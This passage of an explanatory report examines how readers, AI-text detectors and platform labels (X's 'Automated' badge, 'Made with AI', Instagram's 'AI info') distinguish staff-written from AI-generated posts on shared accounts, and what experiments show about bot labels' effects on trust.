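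The verbs in the notice have to match what happened. If the press officer rewrote parts of the text, as Anthropic's editors apparently did, "drafted" should replace "wrote" and "edited" should replace "checked". An operator that publishes a model's essay without agreeing with it should add "Acme does not necessarily share its views", which brings the notice to 30 words. If the officer only glanced at the draft, the notice's second sentence is false, and the post needs the label for an unreviewed reply.

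## Telling authors apart without a label: Trump's two phones, human guesses and AI detectors

Without such a notice, readers have to work out who wrote each post from the post itself. In 2016 they could do this fairly well for Donald Trump's Twitter account, because Twitter still showed what kind of device had sent each tweet.

### Two phones on one account

On 6 August 2016, the visual effects artist Todd Vaziri tweeted that every hyperbolic Trump tweet came from an Android phone and every other one from an iPhone, according to Rafalab's *Text mining*, a chapter of a data-science textbook. He thought that Trump used the Android and his campaign staff used the iPhone. Within days, the data scientist David Robinson tested the idea in *Text analysis of Trump's tweets* on his blog, Variance Explained.

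Robinson downloaded the account's recent tweets and kept 762 from the Android and 628 from the iPhone. Tweets from the Android were more common in the morning, and tweets from the iPhone in the afternoon and early evening. Tweets from the iPhone were 38 times as likely to contain a picture or a link. Most hashtags also came from the iPhone, as did words used to announce events, such as "join" and "tomorrow". Trump also shared other people's tweets by copying them out in quotation marks, and nearly all of these came from the Android. Robinson left them out of his word counts because other people had written them.

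To compare tone, he matched the remaining words against a published list that links words to emotions. On the Android, 321 of 4,901 words were linked to anger, a rate 49% higher than on the iPhone. Words linked to disgust, fear and sadness were 56% to 68% more common on the Android, while positive words were about equally common on both phones.

The comparisons showed that the two phones produced two styles of tweet, but not which style was Trump's. To work that out, Robinson relied on the fact that Trump tweeted from a Samsung Galaxy, which runs Android. Scientific American's *Only Some of @realDonaldTrump’s Tweets Are Actually Donald Trump* said of Vaziri that the analysis had "proved him correct", but Robinson had doubts about a few iPhone tweets that sounded just like Trump. Trump may have dictated them or picked up an iPhone when his own battery was flat. An employee may also have become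 good at imitating him, in which case style alone would not have shown that the employee wrote them.

Robinson returned to the account a year later in Variance Explained's *Text Mining Trump's Twitter*. A bug in his software had fetched only about half of the available tweets, so he switched to an archive of 31,548 that went back to 2009. He concluded that only Trump had ever tweeted from the Android, but that each of the other devices might have carried a mixture of his tweets and other people's. He measured the share of tweets with a hashtag, picture or link, which Trump rarely used. This is slightly circular, since much of the evidence for Trump's habits came from the Android tweets. But there is some outside confirmation, because the last Android tweet went out on 25 March 2017 and Trump's staff said a few days later that he had changed to an iPhone.

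From then on, the device line no longer separated Trump from his staff. A website, didtrumptweetit.com, kept guessing who wrote each tweet, using a program trained on the sort of features Robinson had used. This was possible because the device line had already indicated the probable author of many earlier tweets. Twitter removed the line in late 2022. The line would have been even more useful on the example account than on Trump's, since the operator's software would presumably send all 960 unreviewed replies, while staff would post their ten statements from a phone or a browser.

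### What readers notice

Without the device line, and apart from any tag X attaches automatically, readers have to judge mostly by the wording. In six experiments published by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman in 2023, more than 4,600 people could not reliably tell AI-generated self-descriptions from human ones in professional, hospitality and dating profiles. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, though language models generate all of these easily. The experiments used models older than ChatGPT, but readers of @grok could still make the same mistake about the word "I".

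A more recent experiment tested people on posts that a person had drafted and a model had revised. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite each of six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, using four different prompts. Each of 214 participants judged one original and three rewritten posts, never two versions of the same post. They were right 49.1% of the time, wrong 37.7% of the time, and answered "don't know" the rest of the time. Excluding the "don't know" answers, they were right 56.5% of the time, a little better than a coin toss.

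Most errors were rewritten posts mistaken for human ones. Participants recognised 67.3% of the originals but only 43% of the rewritten posts, because when in doubt they assumed that a person had written the text. A verdict of "human" was therefore weak evidence that a post was original. Of the 419 such verdicts, only 144 (34%) were correct, compared with 25% for picking posts at random.

Participants spotted 48.9% of the posts rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model, but only 37.2% of those rewritten by Gemma3:4b, a small one that runs on an ordinary computer. How much a model had changed a post made no difference to detection. Joos and colleagues think the larger model's polish was more recognisable. If so, readers who go by polish will miss slightly rough generated posts and suspect press officers who write smoothly. Telling a model not to sound like AI didn't help to disguise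 its posts. Participants detected 44.6% of those, compared with 38.7% of the posts whose prompt was simply to refine the text.

The experiment was harder than reading a mixed account in one respect, because every rewritten post had started as a person's draft, and a wholly generated reply may be easier to recognise. But it was also easier in that the researchers asked people to judge who had written each post, while someone scrolling through a feed usually has no reason to wonder.

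Some people are much better than average at spotting AI-generated text. Liam Dugan, who studies such text at the University of Pennsylvania, says in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that most studies find people "quite bad" at detecting it but that some experts do it fairly accurately. The title of a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer describes people who often use ChatGPT for writing as "accurate and robust detectors". But an operator can't count on its customers having that experience, and even an expert has little to go on in a two-sentence reply.

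### Why a bot score doesn't help

Software that gives a whole account a single score can't distinguish staff statements from generated replies. Even a perfect program would have classified @realDonaldTrump as "human" in 2016, because Trump and his staff were all human, but that result wouldn't have shown which of them wrote each tweet.

The example account might not get an accurate score. Chu and colleagues' classifier relied partly on regular gaps between posts. A chatbot that replies whenever somebody tags it posts when people ask, so its gaps can be as irregular as a person's. This could lower the account's score even if the same author wrote the posts.

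An account score gives the base rate, the proportion of posts that a model wrote. Readers need it to interpret a verdict on a single post.

### AI detectors on short and edited posts

An AI-text detector is a program, trained on texts of known origin, that scores one text at a time for how likely it is to be AI-generated. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how the best-known detector, Pangram, gets its training examples. The company starts with writing it knows to be human, then has a language model write new texts on the same topics. It also has the model edit parts of the originals, so that the detector is trained to recognize assisted writing too. Pangram says that its detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of AI ones.

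Outsiders have found false alarms to be very rare on longer texts. The forum LessWrong uses Pangram to screen submissions, and one of its staff tried to win a bounty by finding a text that the detector misclassified. *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of 1,226 passages from before 2020, each at least 100 words long and picked because it seemed likely to be misclassified. The true false-alarm rate for such passages is therefore probably below about 0.25%, which fits Pangram's figure but can't confirm it.

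A standard post on X has room for only about 50 words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is more useful here because it includes shorter passages. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including reviews, blog posts and news articles, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Pangram made no errors or almost none on most of the longer genres. They also looked separately at about 160 human passages of under 50 words and their AI counterparts. They left out one commercial detector, OriginalityAI, because it rejected some of these passages as too short.

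On the short passages, Pangram wrongly flagged 0% to 2.5% of the human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero 0% to 3.3%. The share of AI texts they missed varied more. Pangram did worst on news passages by Claude Opus 4, missing 22%, but the published rates are consistent with a sample of only nine news passages, so it probably missed two. Weighting each genre by the sample size its rates imply gives steadier overall figures. Pangram missed about 1.7% of the AI passages and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the human ones, while GPTZero missed about 9.5% and wrongly flagged 2.4%.

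An operator that wanted to hide its use of a model could escape detection more often than these averages. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites them to look human. GPTZero then missed roughly half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram never missed more than 5%.

The test reveals little about text with two authors, because every passage was either wholly human or wholly generated. Joos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barrot and Aranda in which automatic detectors struggled with AI-edited text. In practice, detectors can overstate the model's part. Ronacher writes that people who use a model as a writing assistant often find that Pangram rates their posts 100% AI, though they don't think of the posts that way. When the investor David Sacks posted a long tweet in September 2026, readers ran it through Pangram within minutes. Pangram rated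 it entirely AI-generated, and Sacks replied that such detectors were bogus. The detector could have been right about the phrasing even if Sacks was right that the argument was his own.

How much text a reader pastes into a detector can also change the result. The essayist Freddie deBoer says that no language model has written or edited anything he publishes. In July 2026 a reader accused him of using AI after Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI. DeBoer (2026) reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that the detector then rated the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, as 100% human. It also rated the section as human when he split it into smaller pieces. It reported high confidence each time. This is one essay, found because a reader was already suspicious, and Ruby's result suggests that such cases are rare. But a reader who wants to check one paragraph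 of a company's announcement would also be testing only an excerpt, as deBoer's accuser did.

On 21 July 2026, two days after deBoer's post, the newsletter host Substack introduced a Pangram scan for readers. *Against Claudefishing*, the chief executive's announcement (Best, 2026), explains that readers can scan posts, notes, replies and comments for an estimate of how much of the text came from AI. The scan covers only texts of more than 100 words published from that day on, and only the person who requests a scan sees the result. Writers can report and remove scans they think are mistaken. Later that week, Substack also let them switch scanning off for any post without scanning it first.

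These limits protect writers from false accusations, which many of them feared. In 404 Media's *Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt*, the ghostwriter Alice Lemee warned that a single false accusation could ruin a writer's reputation. But the limits would also make the scan of little use on a mixed account, because most replies to customers are too short for it and an operator with something to hide in a post could turn the scan off for that post.

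### A scan of the example account

Suppose a reader had a detector that worked on posts of any length, and ran it on a month of posts from the example account. Suppose it missed 5% of AI text and wrongly flagged 2% of human text. Both assumed rates lie between the two detectors' results on passages of under 50 words.

A model composed 990 of the posts, counting the approved drafts, and the detector would miss 5% of them, or about 49. It would correctly pass 98% of the ten staff statements, or just under ten. The reader would be left with about 59 posts that looked human, of which staff had written about ten:

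> 9.8 ÷ (9.8 + 49.5) ≈ 17%

So a post that the detector called human would have about a one-in-six chance of being a staff statement, even though the detector is right 95% of the time about AI text and 98% of the time about human text. The account publishes 99 AI posts for every staff statement, so among 990 AI posts and ten staff statements, the detector would wrongly call about 50 of the AI posts human.

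An "AI" verdict is far more reliable. The detector would correctly flag about 940 posts written by a model and wrongly flag a staff statement only about once every five months. This is valuable to a reader who mainly wants to avoid attributing the chatbot's words to the company.

The share of real staff statements among posts that look human depends heavily on the miss rate. The last row below uses participants' guesses from Joos and colleagues' experiment, leaving out posts they had no opinion about.

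| Who or what judges the posts | AI posts taken for human | Staff statements taken for human | Share of "human" posts by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 49.5 of 990 | 9.8 of 10 | 17% |
| Pangram, at its rates on short passages | 17 of 990 | 9.9 of 10 | 37% |
| GPTZero, at its rates on short passages | 94 of 990 | 9.8 of 10 | 9% |
| Pangram, at the company's own rates | 3 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 75% |
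| Readers, at the experiment's rates | 424 of 990 | 6.7 of 10 | 2% |

None of these sources measured errors on a company's replies to customers, so the table is a rough guide. The table also assumes that staff write their statements without help. If they had a model polish all ten, a detector might flag every one, and the only posts it passed as human would be ones the model wrote.

Readers can improve the odds with less effort by looking at where a post appears. On the example account, all 960 unreviewed replies appear below a request from a member of the public. If staff never publish their statements as replies, ignoring everything below a request leaves 40 posts, of which staff wrote ten, or 25%. That is a higher share than the assumed detector achieved alone. Running the detector on those 40 would label about 11 as human, and staff would have written 87% of them. As on @grok, the method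 fails if staff also answer complaints or a screenshot omits the request.

### Who approved the post

Even a perfect detector would label the 30 approved drafts and the 960 unreviewed replies the same way, because a model wrote them all. But a reader deciding whether to hold the company to a promise in a post needs to know whether an employee read that post before it went out.

Best acknowledges part of this limit, writing that Pangram can't detect whether "great human care" went into a text. Monica Hebert, a Substack writer in her seventies who uses AI tools, objected that a scan can't show who rejected the first version or rewrote the ending. Agents of Influence's *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* similarly argues that platforms use traces of AI as a stand-in for meaningful human authorship because the traces are easier to measure.

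Only someone who knows how the text was produced can supply the rest. Substack lets writers add an optional statement, "How I make this", which readers see next to the scan's result. In one that Substack quotes, a former editor says that Claude does the work of a team of reporters, while the editor checks the sources, edits the drafts, presses "publish" and faces the critics and lawyers the next day. The statement covers composition, approval and responsibility in a few lines, but readers have to take the editor's word for it.

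Institutions rarely explain their accounts so fully. AI Directory, citing a report by *WIRED*, says that Pangram's browser extension labelled several posts on the Pope's official X account as AI-generated and others as human-written. The Vatican didn't respond to the magazine. If the labels were right, someone at the Vatican used a model for some of the posts, perhaps only to translate them. The labels don't show which posts, if any, the Pope approved.

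## Labels on the whole account: X's "Automated" badge and the bot-labelling experiments

The operator of a mixed account knows which posts its software sent, so it doesn't need a detector. The easiest way to disclose some of this is to label the whole account once. X, Instagram and Mastodon have such labels, while Wikipedia requires people and bots to use separate accounts.

### How X's badge works

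Twitter designed the badge for accounts that no person posted from, so one label was accurate for every post. According to Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* (2021), ten developers volunteered to test it on their 532 bots. About 500 belonged to Andrei Taraschuk, whose bots share works of art and who didn't want followers of his Monet account to think they were following Monet. Hannah Kolbeck, whose bot reminds people to add descriptions to their images, had received replies asking "Don't you have a life?" In February 2022 Twitter offered the badge to everyone who ran a bot, according to Engadget's *All Twitter bot accounts can now include a label* (2022).

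According to X's *developer apps* page, the person who manages a bot switches the badge on by opening the bot account's settings, choosing "Automation" and linking the managing account. Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches "Automated" Label for Bots* explains that the manager can switch it off again in the settings. According to Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it*, the profile shows a small robot icon, the word "Automated" and the username of whoever deployed the bot. X adds that the badge may also appear on the account's posts, but it would be the same on each of them because the setting applies to the account. Switching the badge off while publishing a staff statement wouldn't help, since it would presumably be back by the time most people read the statement.

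The username is the most useful part of the badge for someone with a complaint. "Automated by @Acme" identifies an account that a person runs, unlike a "Made with AI" label on a single post. The badge also fits X's *Automation rules*, which make account holders "ultimately responsible for the actions taken with your account", including those of any software they connect to it. This is a condition of using the site and doesn't settle who is legally liable.

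X's guidelines for developers require the badge on automated accounts that post through X's programming interface. These accounts must also state in their profiles that they are bots and who operates them. A bot that replies with AI-generated text needs X's approval in advance and may not impersonate a human. But the guidelines set no threshold for how much automation makes an account "automated", whereas California's legal definition of a bot at least uses "substantially all" of an account's posts. They also contain no instructions for accounts shared by staff and software. The operator of the example account, where software publishes 96% of the posts without review, would still find it hard to argue that the rule didn't apply.

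### The badge on the example account

The "Automated" label is accurate for the 960 unreviewed replies and false for the 10 staff statements. Its accuracy for the 30 approved drafts depends on whether readers think it means that a model wrote the post or that no person was involved in publishing it.

An error on ten posts in 1,000 sounds tolerable, but people don't read all posts equally often. Most generated replies on @grok get very few views, while an announcement goes out to an account's followers. Suppose that replies on the example account average 100 views, allowing for a few popular ones, and that drafts and statements average 5,000:

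| Kind of post | Posts | Is "Automated" right? | Views per post | Total views | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed reply | 960 | Yes | 100 | 96,000 | 32% |
| Approved draft | 30 | Unclear | 5,000 | 150,000 | 51% |
| Staff statement | 10 | No | 5,000 | 50,000 | 17% |

The view counts are invented, and different counts would change the shares considerably. But on any account whose announcements reach far more people than its replies, the badge will be wrong for a larger share of views than of posts.

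X could label individual posts more accurately with information it already has. It can tell whether a post came through the programming interface or from somebody's phone, which is roughly what the old device line under each tweet showed. A badge shown only on posts sent by software would correctly mark the 960 replies and not the ten statements, provided staff didn't send the statements with a scheduling tool that uses the same interface.

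### Instagram, Mastodon and Wikipedia

Instagram's account label was at first closer to what a mixed account needs. People who mostly posted AI-generated content could choose to add an "AI creator" label. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*, it appeared in the profile and alongside the account's content, but if a post had its own "AI info" label, that replaced it. A mixed account could use the same rule to mark posts written by people, with "Written by staff" replacing "Automated" on ten posts a month.

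At the end of August 2026, Instagram changed the label's name to "AI-generated profile" and began penalizing profiles that omit it. The company said users resent learning late that someone they thought was real was made with AI, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. If Instagram detects an AI-generated profile without the label, it notifies the owner and may stop recommending the account to people who don't already follow it. Owners can restore recommendations by adding the label or winning an appeal, Marketing-Interactive reported, and Instagram concedes that its detection will sometimes be wrong. Profiles that add the label voluntarily lose no reach.

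The penalty gives operators a reason to be honest that a voluntary label lacks, but the label now depends on whether the person featured in the pictures "was generated or substantially created with AI", as quoted in Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. Creators who only use AI to help make their content don't need it, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. So Meta's character Liv would need the label even if Meta's employees had typed every caption. The example account, whose profile picture is a company logo, wouldn't need it even though a model composes 99% of its posts. Bell (2026), in *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account*, noted that Instagram wasn't cracking down on other kinds of AI "slop".

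On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, account owners can choose to display a bot badge by ticking a box in their profile settings. The box is meant for accounts that mainly perform automated actions and might not be monitored. Because "mainly" allows for some posts that aren't automated, the badge describes the example account as a whole more accurately than X's does, but readers still can't tell which posts those are. The badge also doesn't name a managing account.

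English Wikipedia avoids the problem by not allowing mixed accounts. Its bot policy requires a bot to have a separate account from its operator's, normally with "bot" in the name and the operator identified on its user page. Operators are responsible for the bot's edits but aren't supposed to use its account themselves, even to answer messages about the bot. If a program only suggests edits and a person confirms each one, that person can usually make them from their own account. Under a similar rule, the example account's 960 replies would go on one account, and its ten statements and 30 approved drafts would go on another.

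### What a bot label does to belief

In most of the published experiments a bot label made little difference, and in a few it did harm. The experiments don't show the gain in trust that Twitter's researchers expected from the badge. The researchers had found that people trusted content more when they knew more about who was sharing it, and they hypothesised that labelled bots would become much more trusted. If they were right, a mistaken badge on a staff statement would do little damage.

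Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *Is that a bot running the social media feed?*, compared a bot with a human agent on Twitter. Participants rated the two as equally credible and equally competent at communicating, but rated the human higher on "social and task attractiveness", roughly how much they would like to know the source and to work with it. The experiment predates modern language models, so participants probably had a much simpler program in mind.

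A study may also find no difference because nobody noticed the label. An experiment in March 2023 used a real account, the Gender Pay Gap Bot, which replies to companies' International Women's Day posts with their own pay figures. The 600 British participants saw a simulated Twitter feed. Two of its three versions included a Procter & Gamble post about equality and a reply saying that the company paid women 21% less than men. The reply had the same wording in both versions, but came from the bot in one and from a user called Taylor Jacobsen in the other.

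The reply made people angrier at the company whether a bot or a user posted it. On a seven-point scale, anger averaged 2.88 after the bot's reply and 2.76 after the user's, compared with 1.77 for people who saw neither. Participants found the two accounts about equally credible, at 4.13 for the bot and 4.08 for the user. But only 27.4% of those who saw the bot's reply could say afterwards that it came from a bot, even though the account's name included the word "bot". The results were much the same among people who remembered the source, but that group was small. A badge in small type on a profile would probably get even less attention than the name.

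A chatbot experiment from August 2026 rules out that explanation, at least for conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a notice that it was an AI and that its content was AI-generated, and 97.8% of them recalled the notice correctly. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 with the notice and 12.6 without it, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The notice made little or no difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was. The paper's full title reports that people were less persuaded when the chatbot disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. This suggests that readers care more about a source's motives than about whether it is a machine.

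In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot took part in group discussions as either a moderator or an ordinary participant, and in the second of two studies some groups saw it labelled as AI. The label made no significant difference to how many distinct arguments people produced, but it may have reduced the moderator's authority. People produced more arguments when the unlabelled bot appeared as a moderator than when it appeared as a participant, but this difference was no longer significant when the bot was labelled. This is weak evidence, because the change could be due to chance. Still, an official account has more authority to lose than an ordinary user, so it would be worth testing directly whether a label reduces that authority.

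### When the label does harm

The experiments that found a loss of trust used more than a neutral label. *Use of bot and content flags to limit the spread of misinformation*, a 2021 study of 299 people in the United States, flagged tweets as coming from bot accounts and as containing misinformation. Participants thought less of the flagged tweets, though the effect was weaker among heavy users of social media. Participants may have been reacting to the accusation of misinformation as much as to the word "bot".

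*Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) reports the largest effects. In the last of its four studies, 500 Americans read a tweet that praised a politician from the party they opposed. Half learned that a human had posted it and half that a bot had. On a seven-point scale, trust in the message averaged 3.02 for the "human" tweet and 1.72 for the "bot" tweet, a gap of 0.94 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. Participants also took the bot's tweet much less seriously. However, the bot group had first read about "tweetstorms", in which bots post many identical messages at once, and had seen the tweet repeated in one. Because the tweet looked like spam and favoured a politician its readers were inclined to dislike, an outage notice from a company that openly runs a bot should fare better.

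*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) measured what Reddit users did rather than what they thought. The researchers gave users one-dollar awards with a short message, from accounts that presented themselves as either a person or a bot. The human account's message began "Hi, Reddit stranger", and the bot's began "I'm a bot, beep boop". The analysis covered 2,442 cases, including a control group that got no award.

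Recipients were significantly more likely to reply to the apparent human. So few replied to the bot that the researchers couldn't compare its different messages. People told by the bot that they had won a lottery also posted less over the next 12 hours than people who got no message (p = 0.027). That second result may not hold up, because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons and reported their p-values without the correction they had planned. The difference in replies is more relevant to a mixed account. If staff ask customers to report a fault, a badge that makes the request look automated could reduce the number who do.

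All these experiments compared a bot with a human, or a labelled bot with the same bot unlabelled. None tested an account that publishes both bot and human posts, so the effect of a bot badge on a statement written by staff can only be inferred. The null results suggest that readers would believe an outage notice about as readily with the badge as without it. But an apology only has value if it comes from the company. A reader could believe every fact in it and still conclude from the badge that nobody at the company had apologised. None of the experiments measured whether readers draw that conclusion.

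### Suspicion without a label

Schweitzer and colleagues' first three studies were about suspicion. In the first, 491 Democrats and Republicans rated tweets from 1 ("definitely a human") to 7 ("definitely a bot"). Republicans rated liberal tweets 3.69 on average, while Democrats rated them 3.17. For conservative tweets, the averages were 4.39 among Democrats and 3.82 among Republicans. Both gaps were about half a standard deviation.

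The second study used tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency as its bot examples and tweets from the same dates as its human examples. Participants rated the agency's tweets as more bot-like (4.26 against 3.29), but the political bias was just as strong for both sets. The agency was known for employing people to write posts, so some of these "bot" tweets may have had human authors, and participants may have been recognising propaganda rather than automation.

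*Not our kind of crowd!*, which reports a survey of 452 Twitter users and a second study of 619 people, also found that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that people overestimate how common bots are, and overestimate it even more after seeing some bots.

People who dislike a message are therefore already inclined to think a machine wrote it. A customer angry about an outage might dismiss the company's explanation as bot output, and if the account has an "Automated" badge, the customer could cite the company's own label as proof.

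### Two accounts instead of one

The alternative is to do what Wikipedia does and give the bot its own account. X already requires the badge to link to a second account, run by a person. If Acme publishes its staff statements on that account, @Acme, and the generated replies on @AcmeBot, then "Automated by @Acme" is true of everything @AcmeBot posts, and the badge links readers to the staff statements. X allows several automated accounts for "related but non-duplicative" purposes, so splitting the posts this way wouldn't break its rules.

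An account name is also harder to lose than a badge. A screenshot that leaves out the user's request usually still includes the name above the reply, and a reporter who quotes a post has to say which account it came from. A model can imitate a signature such as "-BO", but it can't publish from an account its software has no access to.

Staff can still log in to the wrong account. X has a newer type of bot account that prevents this because it has no password or login. It carries a permanent "Automated by @owner" label, and only a program with the right digital key can act through it. These bots can exchange direct messages but can't publish posts, so one couldn't handle the 960 public replies. Someone with the key could still send a handwritten message through the program, but would be unlikely to do so by accident.

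The main drawback of a second account is that it starts with few followers. If the existing account has 100,000 followers and the company opens a new one for staff statements, the first outage notice there will reach almost nobody. X forbids "duplicative or substantially similar posts" across accounts with the same operator, so the company can't copy each statement to both accounts. It can repost them, though, and a repost keeps the original account's name above the text. @AcmeBot could repost all ten statements a month to its followers without appearing to have written them.

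It would be better still to move the bot to a new account and leave the staff on @Acme, which has the followers. A generated reply doesn't need followers, because it appears below the request, where the customer will look for it. The company would lose little reach by moving the 960 replies, although for a while some customers would tag the old name and get no answer. Staff could also use @Acme to correct a bad reply directly below it in the thread, where readers could see that the correction came from a different author.

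Keeping human and bot posts in separate accounts is harder when the bot is the product. People follow and tag @grok because it is Grok, so xAI couldn't easily give the name to its press office and move the chatbot elsewhere. Separating the accounts may not be enough, either. In January 2026, the human statements that CNN found came from other accounts, but news organisations still attributed @grok's replies to the company. If @grok no longer spoke for xAI, the company hadn't told them. An operator that separates its accounts needs to say so in the bot's profile, for example: "Staff never post here. For statements from Acme, see @Acme."

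Under Wikipedia's principle, the approved drafts belong on @Acme, because an employee checked each one and the company adopts it as its own. That account would then also be mixed, with 30 posts written by a model and ten by people, and the drafts would still need their own notice. But an employee would have read all 40 before they were posted, so a customer who wanted to hold the company to a promise would only have to check which account had made it.

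## Labels on single posts: "Made with AI" and its effect on belief

An operator that wants to keep staff and model on one account can label individual posts instead. In early March 2026, X introduced "Content Disclosures", which let authors add the labels "Paid partnership" and "Made with AI" to new or existing posts, according to Roboin Blog's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026).

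### X's switch and its automatic label

To add the AI label, the person posting taps a flag icon and turns on a switch described as "Mark this post as containing synthetically generated content", according to screenshots on Roboin Blog. The word "containing" is broad enough that the label could go on a reply written entirely by a model, a staff statement with a generated picture, or an AI draft that an employee rewrote. On the example account, it would fit all 990 posts that a model composed and perhaps a few of the staff statements.

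X also adds the label automatically. Within weeks of the launch, users complained that it had appeared on posts they hadn't marked. Roboin Blog's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* tested one generated image each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and X labelled only the ChatGPT image. X's internal name for the on-screen notice includes "C2PA", the name of a standard for recording in a file which tools made or edited it. X therefore probably reads those records, though it can't rely on them alone, since Gemini's images have them too. Users could remove a label they had set themselves but not one that X had added.

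On a mixed account, the automatic label could end up on the wrong posts. If staff write an outage notice and attach a map tidied up with an AI tool, X may mark the whole post "Made with AI", and the staff can't remove the label. The 960 generated replies are plain text, with no image for X to check. The published tests used only images and video, so it is unclear whether X ever labels text automatically.

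X also doesn't require authors to label text. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and found that only X didn't require creators to use its label. The only penalty for leaving it off applies to videos of armed conflict. On 3 March 2026, as fake footage of the war in Iran spread on the site, X's head of product said that anyone who posted such AI-generated videos without a disclosure would lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently for a second offence. They could still post the videos, as 404 Media (2026) pointed out. X can also limit the visibility of synthetic media that it considers deceptive and harmful, but an ordinary unlabelled reply to a customer breaks neither rule.

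X is now testing more detailed labels. At a conference in New York on 10 November 2026, its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed example labels that explain how AI was used in a post and why X's system flagged it. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that the explanations should make it easier for creators to dispute a label, and that X could use their objections to train its detection. A label saying that the image was edited with AI would be accurate on the outage notice, where "Made with AI" is misleading. The new labels would help less with text, because the operator would still have to tell X how a model had been used.

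### Instagram's "AI info"

In May 2024, Meta started labeling posts "Made with AI", and creators were surprised to find the label on photos with only minor AI edits. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta itself submitted. The new wording is harder to object to, mostly because it gives people less information.

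According to Meta's help page *How to identify AI content on Meta products*, an "AI info" label appears on a post if its file carries a signal that AI created it. If the signal is only that AI modified the file, people have to open the post's menu to see the label. Creators had to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio themselves, but not images.

On 2 December 2026 Instagram extended the requirement to realistic images. Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that Instagram will also stop recommending posts that lack a required label, a penalty it already applied to unlabelled AI-generated profiles. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the new rules for posts also apply on Facebook, but doubts that Meta will enforce them effectively.

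The requirement covers images, video and audio, but not text. An "AI info" label on a company's Instagram post therefore usually refers to the picture, and either an employee or a model may have written the caption. X's switch covers more kinds of content, but X leaves authors to decide whether to use it for text.

### How often platforms apply their labels

To test automatic labelling, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them in September 2026. A day later, the four platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 and X 7 of 17. X's detection had improved since March, and it labelled every file from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but none from the other six tools. The researchers used new, empty accounts and did not try to disguise the files, 15 of which still had machine-readable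 marks from the tools that made them.

Platforms did worse with posts from the public. The researchers searched for terms such as "war" and "flood", then checked a sample of the results by eye for deepfakes. Following EU guidance, they defined deepfakes as realistic fakes that a viewer could take for authentic. Of the 43 they found, 14 (33%) had a label. Their own judgments were also imperfect, since five posts in which they had found no clear sign of AI had a platform's AI label.

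Even so, labelling has probably improved. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a June 2025 audit, found labels on three of 13 AI-generated posts on Instagram, while TikTok left 58% of such posts unlabelled in one collection and 41% in another. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite an upload test from earlier in 2026 in which Instagram labelled 14% of the files. The tests used different files and search terms, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

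All these audits covered pictures and video. Much of the platforms' success depended on marks inside the files, and a plain-text reply has no file to hold them. Even for pictures and video, creators themselves had applied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. An operator should assume that a text post will have a label only if the operator adds one.

### Experiments with labelled text

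A label on a text can change whether readers believe AI wrote it, how accurate they think it is, how much they trust its author and how much it persuades them. It can have a large effect on whether they believe AI wrote the text without changing how much the text persuades them.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Of those who saw no label, 31% thought AI wrote the message, 39% thought a person did,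 and the others weren't sure.

The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with or without a label. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label probably weakened the messages by less than two points, if at all. It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were or how willing they were to share them. Among older participants, however, support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human expert label.

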